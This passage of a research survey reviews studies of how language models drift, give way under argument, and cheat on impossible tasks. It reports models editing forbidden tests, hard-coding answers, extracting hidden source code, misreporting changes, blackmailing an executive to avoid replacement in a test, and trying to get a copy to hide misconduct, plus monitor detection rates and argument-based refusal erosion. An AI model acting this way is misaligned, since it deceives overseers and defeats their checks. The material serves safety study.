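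The models in the original experiment also limit how far its results apply. All three were open models well behind the best commercial systems, and none wrote a reasoning trace (the researchers had switched off Qwen's reasoning mode). A reasoning model might write in its trace that a conversation is becoming strange and return to its default character before it answers. It might equally reason in the new character, and the added text would then reinforce the drift.

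## Arguing with a model over many turns

In an argument, the user rejects what the model has said and keeps objecting after it replies, whereas persona drift can happen without any disagreement. A long argument gives the model many chances to side with the user regardless of the merits, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*.

An argument could change a model's opinions, values or refusals. A model changes its opinion if it defends biofuel at the start of a debate and opposes it at the end. It adopts a new value if it starts putting personal success ahead of other people's welfare across many unrelated questions. It drops a refusal if it answers a harmful request that it would otherwise decline. A model can also agree with a user without changing how it acts. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a model's stated belief, which is its answer when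 asked what it believes, from its behaviour, which is the action it chooses when it can use tools.

### Ten rounds of rebuttal

Kelley and Riedl studied whether models become more sycophantic when given information about the user (*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, 2026). They tested nine models in single exchanges but used only Qwen3 235B, an open model, for long conversations, in which it played both sides of a debate.

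The debates used 100 assigned positions, such as the claim that entrepreneurship is inherently beneficial to society. The defender first wrote about 250 words supporting its position. The challenger then wrote rebuttals of 150 to 200 words over ten rounds, and the defender answered each one. After every round, a judge model, GPT-4o mini, decided whether the defender had reversed its position. Minor concessions did not count as reversals.

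In the generic version, the defender had no information about the challenger. In the personalized version, it received a short invented biography of the challenger. In the most personal version, the challenger also argued from the experiences, relationships and feelings of the person in the biography.

Reversals became more common as the debates went on (regression coefficient 0.50, standard error 0.03). The biography alone had no significant effect, but arguments from personal experience led to more reversals than generic arguments did (coefficient 0.87). Kelley and Riedl found a similar pattern in conversations where a simulated user wanted something that conflicted with a long-term goal, such as a purchase that would break a budget. Over ten turns, the model increasingly supported the immediate wish.

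The debates measured whether a model gave way on an opinion that the researchers had assigned to it. The defender's instructions also allowed it to reconsider if the counterarguments were compelling, so some reversals may have been reasonable. No debate ran for ten rounds without rebuttals, so it is hard to separate the effect of the arguments from that of a longer conversation. A one-turn test did control for length. A short passage about Washington, D.C. did not make Qwen3 235B more open to a user's disagreement, while a biography of similar length did.

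### What the coefficient means in probabilities

A coefficient of 0.50 does not mean that the probability of a reversal rises by 50 percentage points. Kelley and Riedl used a logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds. If p is the probability that the defender has reversed its position by round t, the model has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + 0.50 × t

where a depends on the topic and the kind of challenger. Assuming that t rises by one each round, every further round multiplies the odds by e^0.50, or about 1.65. The standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.55 to 1.75 for this multiplier. Over the nine steps from round 1 to round 10, the odds grow by a factor of about 90.

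The effect on the probability depends on where it starts:

| Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 8 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 48 |
| 5 | 8 | 83 |
| 20 | 29 | 96 |

Kelley and Riedl plot the reversal rates but do not state a starting rate in the text, and the coefficient alone is compatible with every row. It shows that reversals became much more likely than at the start, but not whether they were common.

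The standard error may also be too small. A defender that reverses its position in round 6 will probably still hold the new one in round 7, so the ten judgements from a debate are not independent. The regression allowed for differences between topics but apparently not between debates on the same topic. It also assumed that each round adds the same amount to the log-odds, but other experiments suggest that the effect of pressure often varies between rounds.

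### Whether better arguments work better

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), eight models faced three pushes towards an answer. In the 2,453 cases where a model ended up adopting the user's answer, the shift began right after the first push 84% of the time, after the second 9% and after the third 7%. If a model had the same small chance of giving way each time, each push would account for about a third of the cases. In these conversations, a model that withstood the first push usually withstood the other two.

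Older results for GPT-4o differ. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) describes repeating the same pressure for ten turns after the model had made a correct medical decision. The model typically first changed its decision around the fourth to sixth turn, although the user had offered no new information. The timing evidently depends on the model and the task, and a test with only three turns of pressure would miss a change that comes in the fifth.

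The content of the pressure mattered little in several of these experiments. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, models adopted the user's answer in 15.0% of cases after plain repetition, 12.9% after fallacious arguments and 13.2% after emotional appeals. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports that the wrong arguments models resisted were more confident, on average, than the ones that changed their answers. Models that expressed more uncertainty in their first answers were more likely to change them later. These are correlations, but they suggest a model's initial certainty matters more than how forcefully the user argues.

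Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, because the user may be right. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, therefore challenged seven models on questions they had answered correctly and on questions they had answered wrongly. If H is the share of correct challenges that a model accepts and F is the share of wrong ones, its ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

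where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that accepts 90% of correct challenges and 60% of wrong ones has a d′ of 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. A more stubborn model that accepts 40% of correct challenges and 10% of wrong ones has a d′ of −0.25 + 1.28, which is also 1.03. The stubborn model gives way far less often but is no better at recognising a valid correction.

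Only the two GPT-6 models in the study were good at telling correct challenges from wrong ones. Wording a challenge more strongly had little further effect, but citing a source that the model could not look up made five of the seven models more likely to give in and four of them worse at telling the difference. Instructing the models to change an answer only on verifiable grounds mostly affected how readily they gave in, and it made just one of them better at telling correct challenges from wrong ones.

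Language models can sometimes be argued out of even very basic facts. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) argued with eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 about five facts, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They offered no evidence against the facts, relying instead on general scepticism about what a model can know and on appeals to friendship. In some conversations, models abandoned the facts or suspended judgement, though some newer models resisted longer and rejected pressure that had worked on earlier ones. The researchers adapted each conversation to the model's replies while looking for an approach that worked, so their result shows that such conversations exist, but not how often an ordinary argument would succeed.

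### Whether a concession lasts

Some models give in without any sign that the argument has convinced them. *SPINE* (2026) examines models' reasoning traces from the point where they abandoned a correct position under sustained pressure. A judge model, Claude Fable 5, found that the trace typically still contained the correct position. This looks like a case of competing objectives, in which the model still has the right answer but agrees with the user anyway. However, traces are imperfect evidence of what determines a reply, and a trace can mention a position without endorsing it.

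In *SPINE*, emotional pressure weakened the models' positions more often than any other tactic, in 44% of the turns that used it. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* found that emotional appeals did no better than repetition. The results may differ because *SPINE* counted any weakening of a position, while *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* counted adoption of the user's answer. The simulated user in *SPINE* also chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional pressure when a model's position was already weakening.

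If models give way without being convinced, some should later change back. In conversations where the user's mood shifted, GPT-5.6 Luna withdrew 57% of its earlier concessions by the fourth turn, and Claude Sonnet 5 withdrew 56%. In the clinical experiment, GPT-4o changed 23% of its decisions when the user simply disagreed, but on average its answer differed from the original in only about one round. When the user named a specific wrong answer, changes were less common but lasted longer, perhaps because the model had an alternative to repeat in later turns. Final accuracy in this condition was 84%, the lowest of any.

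Recovery also depends on the model. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests four open models with a first challenge and then a further counterargument. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1 recovered in about half of cases. Nemotron 3 Super gave way least often at the first challenge (24%), so a developer who tested only the first reply would have ranked it the firmest of the four. However, the counterargument made its position worse in 32% of cases, compared with 14% for Qwen 3 32B.

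### A value that fades over 100 turns

A value should affect answers on many subjects, unlike an opinion about biofuel or a medical decision, so its persistence requires a different test. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B at the start of a conversation to answer as a person who strongly values, or strongly rejects, the welfare of people close to them, a value psychologists call benevolence. They then asked the models 100 questions from a questionnaire about values without repeating the instruction.

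A judge model ranked each answer against texts whose support for benevolence the researchers had already estimated. A statistical model converted the rankings into a score from −10 (strong opposition) to +10 (strong support). Kim and colleagues ran the sequence 50 times for each condition, shuffling the questions, and averaged the scores over blocks of 20 turns.

Both the positive and the negative value gradually faded towards neutral, the negative one slightly faster. A model's earlier answers stay in the conversation, so if consistency with them were the main influence, both values should have persisted or grown stronger. The opening instruction may have lost influence as it became a smaller part of the text, or each new question may have drawn a fairly ordinary answer.

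*Drift No More?* (2025) offers a way to describe such a return. It measures how far a model's replies diverge from those of a reference model, and finds that the divergence fluctuates around a limited level instead of growing with every turn. In the paper's equation, the next divergence equals the current one plus a systematic push and random variation, minus the effect of any reminders. If the push shrinks large divergences, the conversation settles at an equilibrium. For an injected value, each turn might remove 5% of the remaining gap between the model's answers and the equilibrium, which would leave about 36% of the gap after 20 turns (0.95^20) and less than 1% after 100. The 5% is only an illustration, but a value could fade steadily in this way without anyone arguing against it.

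It is less certain that the models returned to their trained default. Zero on this scale is neutral, but a model's usual answers may support benevolence. Kim and colleagues describe no comparison run of the same 100 questions without the opening instruction, so the fading could reflect a return to the default or a general weakening of any expressed value. Gemma 3 27B scored its own answers as well as Qwen's. Nobody presented an argument to the models, so the experiment measured how an assigned value faded, not resistance to persuasion.

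### Opposite pushes on the same value

In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested models against a user who keeps arguing, in ten-turn conversations about everyday decisions such as whether to leave a stable job for freer work or use a limited budget for one's own department. Five scenarios set self-direction against security, and the other five set universalism, meaning concern for everyone's welfare, against power. Gemma 4 31B played the user, and the assistants were Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B.

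The researchers pushed the assistant towards one value and had the user push for the same value or the opposite one. They used four methods on the assistant: a fixed instruction, an instruction with reminders when it strayed, and two ways of changing its activations directly. After each reply, they used a probe on the activations to estimate how strongly the assistant expressed each value. They then subtracted one value's standardised score from the other's, so zero means the two scores are equal.

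Without steering, all three models generally leaned towards self-direction and universalism. When only the user pushed for a value, the assistant tended to follow. When the user and assistant pushed in opposite directions, the side that matched the assistant's original leaning won in 39 of 48 comparisons, whether that was the user or the assistant. The comparisons cover three models, two pairs of values, four methods and two opposing arrangements. They are not independent, because they share the same models and scenarios, but 39 is well above the 24 expected if the original leaning made no difference.

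Early success often did not last. In one condition, an instruction told the assistant to favour self-direction while the user argued for security. Qwen's score in favour of self-direction fell from 2.10 in the first turn to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second, and stayed there. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell more slowly, from 1.13 to 0.40, while Llama 3.1 8B's held steady. In another condition, both the user and the instruction favoured power. Llama 3.1 8B moved towards power for three or four turns but had returned to universalism by the seventh.

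The first turn may account for part of the 39 wins, because Liscio and colleagues decided the winner by averaging over all ten turns. They gave every conversation in a scenario the same opening message, so the user could not push the model before its first reply. If Qwen had scored 2.10 in one turn and 0.25 in each of the other nine, its average would be about 0.44, and nearly half of that would come from the first turn. An average over the last five turns would better test which side prevailed after a sustained argument.

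Changing the activations made the models revert less, but in some conditions it also made them repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. In the worst case, Qwen's coherence score fell from about 84 out of 100 to 22. In those conditions, the models had not adopted a value in any useful sense, because they could not hold a conversation.

The probe is only moderately accurate, and the researchers did not check its readings of these conversations against human judgements. It also measures the difference between two values, so a falling score could mean that one value weakened, the other strengthened, or both. But the experiment is closer to a real argument about values than *VALUEFLOW* is. User pressure shifts the values a model expresses, but the model's original leaning affects how far they shift, and an instruction that works in the first reply may have little effect by the second.

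### Opinions, values and refusals can come apart

Neither the ten-round debates nor the value conversations tested whether an argument makes a model drop a refusal. Kim and colleagues did count refusals in separate single-prompt tests. Claude Sonnet 4 and Phi-4 both changed their expressed values very little when told to reject other people's welfare. But Claude often refused to play someone with that view, while Phi-4 rarely refused and tended to give a balanced answer. A model can therefore keep its values without refusing, so its refusal rate is a poor measure of how firmly it holds them.

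Basta and colleagues directly compared giving way on an answer with breaking a rule. In their second experiment, the models acted as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. The users applied much the same kinds of pressure as in the question-answering experiment. Five of the seven models never broke the rule, including some that had readily abandoned correct answers. Ministral 3B broke it mainly when users claimed authority, and Ministral 8B reported changes it had not made.

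So a model that gives in easily on factual questions won't necessarily give in on an action. This is encouraging for trained refusals, but the comparison is not exact. The support agents had a short written rule and a system message that settled the matter, whereas a model deciding whether to refuse often has to judge how harmful a request is. A user has more opportunity to persuade the model when the rule is open to interpretation.

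Amer, a safety tester writing on the forum LessWrong, claims that a long conceptual argument can get models to drop their refusals, and that it works better on more capable models. The post gives no method or data for checking the claim, and Amer calls the comparison between models a qualitative judgement. The forum's moderators rejected the post under their rules against work that relies on language models and against basic case studies of conversations, though they said they had not necessarily reviewed the case in detail.

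A larger model might be easier to persuade because it can follow a longer argument, or harder because it can find flaws in it. Experiments with requests written as verse found no consistent effect of model size, but they offer little guidance on persuasion because a poem disguises a request without giving reasons to fulfil it.

### A controlled test of argument

To test the claim, researchers could put the same request at the end of three kinds of conversation. In the first, the user gives a strong argument for why the model should answer. In the second, the user gives a weak argument for the same conclusion. The third is about something unrelated. All three should have the same number of turns and about the same amount of text. Researchers could also send the request with no preceding conversation to measure the model's ordinary refusal rate.

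The comparisons would separate the effects of persistence, length and argument quality, which are easily confused. If the strong and weak arguments led to harmful answers equally often, and more often than the unrelated text, persistence would matter more than reasoning. If all three conversations raised the rate of harmful answers equally, length would be the likely cause. Only a higher rate after the strong argument than after the weak one would show that the quality of the argument matters.

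People who don't know the models' results should rate the strength of the arguments in advance. Otherwise, researchers might call an argument strong because it worked. Basta and colleagues used human ratings of strength this way for their pressure statements. Strong and weak versions of an argument should also match in tone and vocabulary, since a model might respond to academic language instead of the reasoning.

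Measuring the effect of size requires models from one family with similar training, such as the 3B, 8B and 14B versions of Ministral 3 that Basta and colleagues compared. Even the largest of these is far smaller than a leading commercial model, so a developer would have to repeat the test on its own models of different sizes. As with verse, a separate run should check that each model understood the text, in this case by asking it to summarise the argument.

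The claim about capability concerns a difference between differences:

(strong − weak, larger model) − (strong − weak, smaller model)

Suppose the rate of harmful answers is 20% when the larger model is given the strong argument and 10% in the other three conditions. With independent samples, an experiment would need about 200 requests per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point difference within the larger model. It would need about 340 in each of the four conditions to have the same chance of showing that the strong argument has a larger effect on the larger model than on the smaller one. Using the same requests in every condition would probably reduce these numbers, but a handful of impressive conversations would still be far from enough.

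The choice of scale also matters, because the same effect on the odds of refusal can look larger in percentage points for a model that refuses less often to begin with. Researchers should report results on both scales and decide before the test which one they will base their conclusion on.

Judges should see only the request and the final reply, not the earlier conversation, the model's name or the condition, because a judge model that reads a strong argument might become more lenient itself. Someone else would first need to remove any mention of the argument from the replies. People should also check a sample from every condition.

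The test should measure opinions and values as well as refusals, and measure them all again after several ordinary turns. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) describes a suitable follow-up for moral opinions, in which a model that has adopted a planted position is given an argument for its original view. The same check after a model drops a refusal would show whether it refuses again when given an argument for refusing.

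## Tasks that are very hard or impossible

A task that is too hard can put a model under pressure even when nobody argues with it or asks for anything harmful. The objective of completing the task then competes with the objective of being honest about the result. The trained default is to work within the rules and report failure if necessary.

Difficulty might just make a model's mistakes more frequent and less predictable, or it might lead the model to regularly do something its developers clearly did not want, such as faking a solution. Repeating the task can average out random mistakes, but not a steady tendency to cheat.

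### Bias, variance and incoherence

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) separated consistent from erratic errors by giving models the same question many times. *Bias* is the part of the error that stays the same across attempts, and *variance* is the part that changes. They kept each model fixed and varied only the random sampling of its output and, in some experiments, the example questions in the prompt. Statisticians usually apply these terms to a model retrained on different data.

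For coding tasks, they measured error as the share of automatic tests that a program fails. If p is the share of attempts that pass a given test, then

average error = bias² + variance

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

*Incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its errors have no consistent part.

Suppose a task has four tests, and two models each fail exactly one of them on every attempt. Model A always fails the fourth test. Its squared bias is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.25, its variance is 0, and its incoherence is 0. Model B fails each test equally often, so its probability of passing any given test, p, is 0.75. Its squared bias is 0.25² = 0.0625, its variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and its incoherence is 0.1875 / 0.25 = 0.75. Both models have a total error of 0.25, but someone using model A knows which part of the program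 to fix.

### Longer reasoning, harder questions, larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The questions covered graduate-level science, general knowledge, software repairs, and the models' attitudes to topics such as being shut down. In all the main comparisons, incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

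Models were also less accurate on the questions that led to long reasoning, so length partly reflects difficulty. To separate the two, the researchers split the attempts at each science question at that question's median reasoning length. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same in both groups. The researchers found the same pattern in software repairs when they measured length by the number of actions.

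Even this comparison doesn't establish that longer reasoning causes erratic errors. A model may reason for longer on a particular attempt because it is uncertain. Some wrong answers may also be plausible only after a long argument, which would make answers from long attempts more varied for any model. When Hägele and colleagues set the reasoning budget themselves, a larger budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Zaremba and colleagues found a similar contrast between raising the reasoning level and traces that happened to run long.

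Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and tended to become more incoherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Gemma 3 followed the same trend on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but Llama 3 did not. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

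Averaging several answers reduces variance. Hägele and colleagues found that o4-mini's variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while its bias stayed the same. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent cannot average an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

The questions about shutdown are the closest to trained behaviour. When the researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 one question about being disconnected, it switched between the two answer options almost every time. They picked this example because it was among the most variable, so it isn't typical. Still, it shows that a model may have no stable default on a subject developers care about, which a test with one reply per question would miss.

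### What incoherence leaves out

The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that incoherence stayed level or fell with model size in most of the paper's experiments. For Gemma 3, it fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. The post also points out that incoherence does not measure how large the errors are. If a model's variance is 0.001 and its bias is 0.000001, nearly all of its error is variance, but this would not be evidence that it lacks consistent goals.

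Part of this problem follows from the formula for the coding measure. For a single test, incoherence is p(1 − p) / (1 − p), which is just p, the share of attempts that pass. A model that passes half the time scores 0.5, and one that passes 99 times in 100 scores 0.99. A better model can therefore look more incoherent simply because it rarely fails. This doesn't readily explain why incoherence rose on harder tasks, where models fail more often, but it complicates comparisons between models of different ability.

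The post's other main objection is that a lack of ability differs from an unwanted goal. A small model that always gives the same wrong answer to a physics question has high bias because it doesn't know the physics. Most of the experiments measured errors of this kind, so they are little help in predicting what a very capable model would try to do. In a reply, the researchers' side accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The paper now calls its measure "error-incoherence".

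Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, rejected the further charge that the paper assumes away models that scheme against their developers. He replied that a scheming model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias. This is correct if the test includes a situation in which the model acts on its hidden goal. But on an ordinary exam, such a model might answer everything correctly, leaving no error to divide into bias and variance.

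### Coding tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested whether models break the rules when they cannot succeed honestly. It made existing coding tasks impossible by changing their automatic tests to contradict the written description. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. The instructions told the model to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any program that passes must violate the description, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate, and the ideal score is 0%.

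One set contains 103 short programming problems, and the other contains 349 repairs to real software. Each task has a one-off version, in which a single test has the wrong expected result, and a conflicting version, in which two tests require incompatible results. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes to the tests. For the software repairs, Zhong and colleagues discarded any task whose changed tests passed with either the original correct repair or no repair. They could not check the short problems this way because those have no standard solutions.

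On the one-off software repairs, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 48%. With 349 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points. GPT-5 cheated less on the conflicting repairs (54%), where the contradiction is easier to see, and it cheated on only 3 of the 103 one-off short problems.

Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, although the instructions expressly forbade it. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including writing a special case for the exact input in the test and redefining equality so that a value would count as equal to anything.

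Zhong and colleagues conclude that more capable models generally cheat more, though the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. The cheating rate counts only successful attempts, so a weaker model that tries to cheat and fails is recorded as not cheating. This could account for part of the trend.

Surprisingly, models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier software repairs than of harder ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a difficult repair takes time to understand, even for a model that is only looking for a shortcut. The result could also arise because only successful cheating was counted. Either way, it doesn't support the idea that models cheat because a task is laborious, since they often cheated on repairs they could have made quite easily if the tests had allowed an honest pass.

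### Stricter instructions and permission to stop

Zhong and colleagues tried four wordings of the instructions on the conflicting short problems. In the loosest, they told the model to implement the description and pass all the tests without modifying them. In the strictest, they told it to stop if a test contradicted the description and not to shape the code to fit the tests. The wording did not significantly affect performance on the original problems, but it had a large effect on cheating. They also compared a looser and a stricter wording on the software repairs, and then added an option to end the task by asking for human help.

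| Change | Conflicting tasks | Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92 | 1 |
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | o3 | over 85 | 33 |
| Stricter instructions | Software repairs | GPT-5 | 66 | 54 |
| Stricter instructions | Software repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55 | 50 |
| Option to stop | Software repairs | GPT-5 | 54 | 9 |
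| Option to stop | Software repairs | o3 | 49 | 12 |

On the software repairs, stricter wording reduced cheating by GPT-5 only moderately, and the five-point drop for Claude Opus 4.1 could be due to chance. The option to stop reduced cheating by the OpenAI models much more than stricter wording did, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. By default, a model that failed the tests received feedback and had to continue for a fixed number of turns, even if it had honestly explained the problem. Much of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3 therefore depended on a set-up that required models to keep trying when no solution existed.

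Restricting access to the tests also helps. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero but made models worse at the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved normal performance and stopped models from editing them, but models could still write special cases for them.

Models from 2026 still cheat on these tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time on impossible coding problems, and 20% of the time when the prompt discouraged cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45% of the time without that instruction and 37.5% with it. On impossible tasks that required operating a computer's graphical interface, the instruction reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with it (31.6%) than without it (24%). So an instruction that reduces cheating in one model may not reduce it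 in another. These rates aren't comparable with those from ImpossibleBench because the tasks differ.

### An internal representation of desperation

Experiments with instructions show when models cheat, but not what happens inside them. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) examines this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers chose 171 emotion words and had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. Each emotion had a characteristic pattern of activations, which they call an emotion vector.

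The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test prompt, a user reported taking a dose of a painkiller and asked for advice. As the researchers raised the dose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active, even though only the number had changed.

The researchers then gave the model coding tasks with requirements it could not meet. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the lists in the tests shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. Developers call it *reward hacking* when a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. The "desperate" vector was weak during the first attempt, rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating,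 and fell once the tests passed.

The rise in the "desperate" vector's activation before cheating could be a by-product of failure, so the researchers also changed the activations directly. Across a set of similar tasks, adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often, and adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less. These opposite effects make it unlikely that just any change to the activations would increase cheating. An early version of the model showed the same pattern in a test where it played an office assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It chose blackmail in 22% of cases without intervention, more often with the "desperate" vector added, and less often with the "calm" vector added.

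When the researchers reduced the "calm" vector, the model cheated more and wrote outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning stayed methodical and showed no sign of emotion, so someone who read only the reasoning could have missed the change.

The experiment shows that a pattern associated with desperation influences the model's behaviour. This could be true whether or not the model experiences anything, and Anthropic states that the results do not show that Claude feels desperate. The vectors also mostly track the emotion relevant to the current passage. The "desperate" vector became active when the model read a frantic email from someone else, and when the model writes fiction, the vectors temporarily follow the character's emotions. This is more consistent with a general representation of what desperate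 people do than with a lasting mood.

The account also fits the persona selection model, because the emotion vectors come from pretraining and the assistant character may draw on them where its training gives no clear guidance. People in stories who run out of time and options often cut corners. But repeated failure cannot explain all the cheating in ImpossibleBench. Averaged over models, cheating on the conflicting repairs was 33% with a single submission and rose only to 38% when models could submit repeatedly. The models may have seen failures before submitting, though, because they had tools to run code.

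### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

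The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | over 270 | not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but this may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have completed some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit of the interval exceeds five years of full-time work. The Decoder reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so a few results can change the estimate substantially.

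METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions because of this review, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

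### What kind of failure cheating is

A model may cheat because it misunderstood the task, which is a failure of competence. It may instead have understood the instructions but given more weight to passing the tests, which is a failure of instruction following. Cheating is a failure of alignment if the model pursues a high score in a way it can tell people would not want, particularly if it hides what it did. These explanations overlap but have different remedies.

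In some cases, the model may have misunderstood the task. In one ImpossibleBench task, the instructions called for a fix that would replace outdated database settings, but the altered test required the program to prefer the old ones. Claude Opus 4.1 did what the test required and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misread the task. Programmers do sometimes treat tests as a more reliable guide than instructions to what a program should do. If misunderstanding is the problem, more capable models and clearer tests should help.

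Incompetence explains little of GPT-5's cheating, though. When it had the option to stop, its cheating rate on the conflicting repairs fell by 45 percentage points, so it must have been able to recognise many of the contradictions. On the short problems its rate fell from 92% to 1%, which suggests that much of the cheating there came from failing to infer which instruction had priority. Developers can fix this with little effort by stating the priority and providing a way to report an impossible task. But GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the conflicting repairs under strict instructions, so wording alone is an unreliable safeguard.

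The desperation experiment is evidence that the tendency to cheat can change while the task and the instructions stay the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour also looks more like misalignment than confusion, since finding hidden source code takes a lot of skill. OpenAI told METR about incidents during internal use in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. But METR did not investigate alignment in depth, and it notes that the wording of its tasks could have affected how often the model cheated.

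If cheating is an alignment problem, greater capability could make it worse. Hägele and colleagues point out that part of a model's bias can come from a gap between what training rewards and what developers intended. A model rewarded for passing tests by any means may learn to cheat on them. Averaging over repeated attempts would not remove this bias, and a more capable model would find more ways to cheat. Developers would then have to change what training rewards, as well as monitor the model's work.

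Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, used as monitors, detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on ImpossibleBench's short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the software repairs. Training a model not to show signs of cheating could lower these rates. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the content of reasoning traces, because such training might teach a model to conceal its intentions. METR is partly reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misconduct, since OpenAI detected and reported it. It would be more worried if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

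## Two million real conversations

Researchers devised most of the prompts in the experiments on verse, puzzles and arguments, so the results do not show whether people who get harmful replies in practice write similar prompts. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) investigated this using 2,224,629 conversations from six public datasets. They found that the language of jailbreaks was hardly more complex than that of ordinary conversations. They concluded that human ingenuity limits how sophisticated jailbreaks become, but their measurements only weakly support this.

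### The conversations

Almost 90% of the conversations came from two datasets, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected WildChat by offering free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to have their chats recorded. The rest came from ShareGPT (a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations), the crowdsourced Open Assistant collection, and two contests at the hacker conference DEF CON in which participants tried to make models misbehave.

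Creo and colleagues sorted the conversations using software that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if the user's text and the model's text both scored above 0.5, as an unsuccessful one if only the user's text did, and as normal otherwise. This gave 36,288 successful jailbreaks (1.6%), 73,941 unsuccessful ones (3.3%) and about 2.1 million normal conversations.

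They then sampled up to 10,000 conversations of each type from each dataset. Some datasets didn't have that many, so the analysis covered 103,981 conversations, less than 5% of the total. Jailbreaks make up at least 45% of this sample, compared with 5% of the full collection. Sampling this way is sensible for comparing the types, but the sample does not represent typical use.

### Measuring complexity

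No single number captures how complex a text is, so Creo and colleagues used twelve measures. Five of them show the range:

- Predictability is how well a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, can guess each next word or part of a word.
- Vocabulary variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The dog chased the cat" has four different words out of five, which gives 0.8.
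- Compression is how much a program can shorten the text by exploiting repetition.
- Readability is an estimate of how hard the text is to read, from formulas such as Flesch-Kincaid.
- Memory load is how densely the text refers to people, places and things that a reader has to keep track of.

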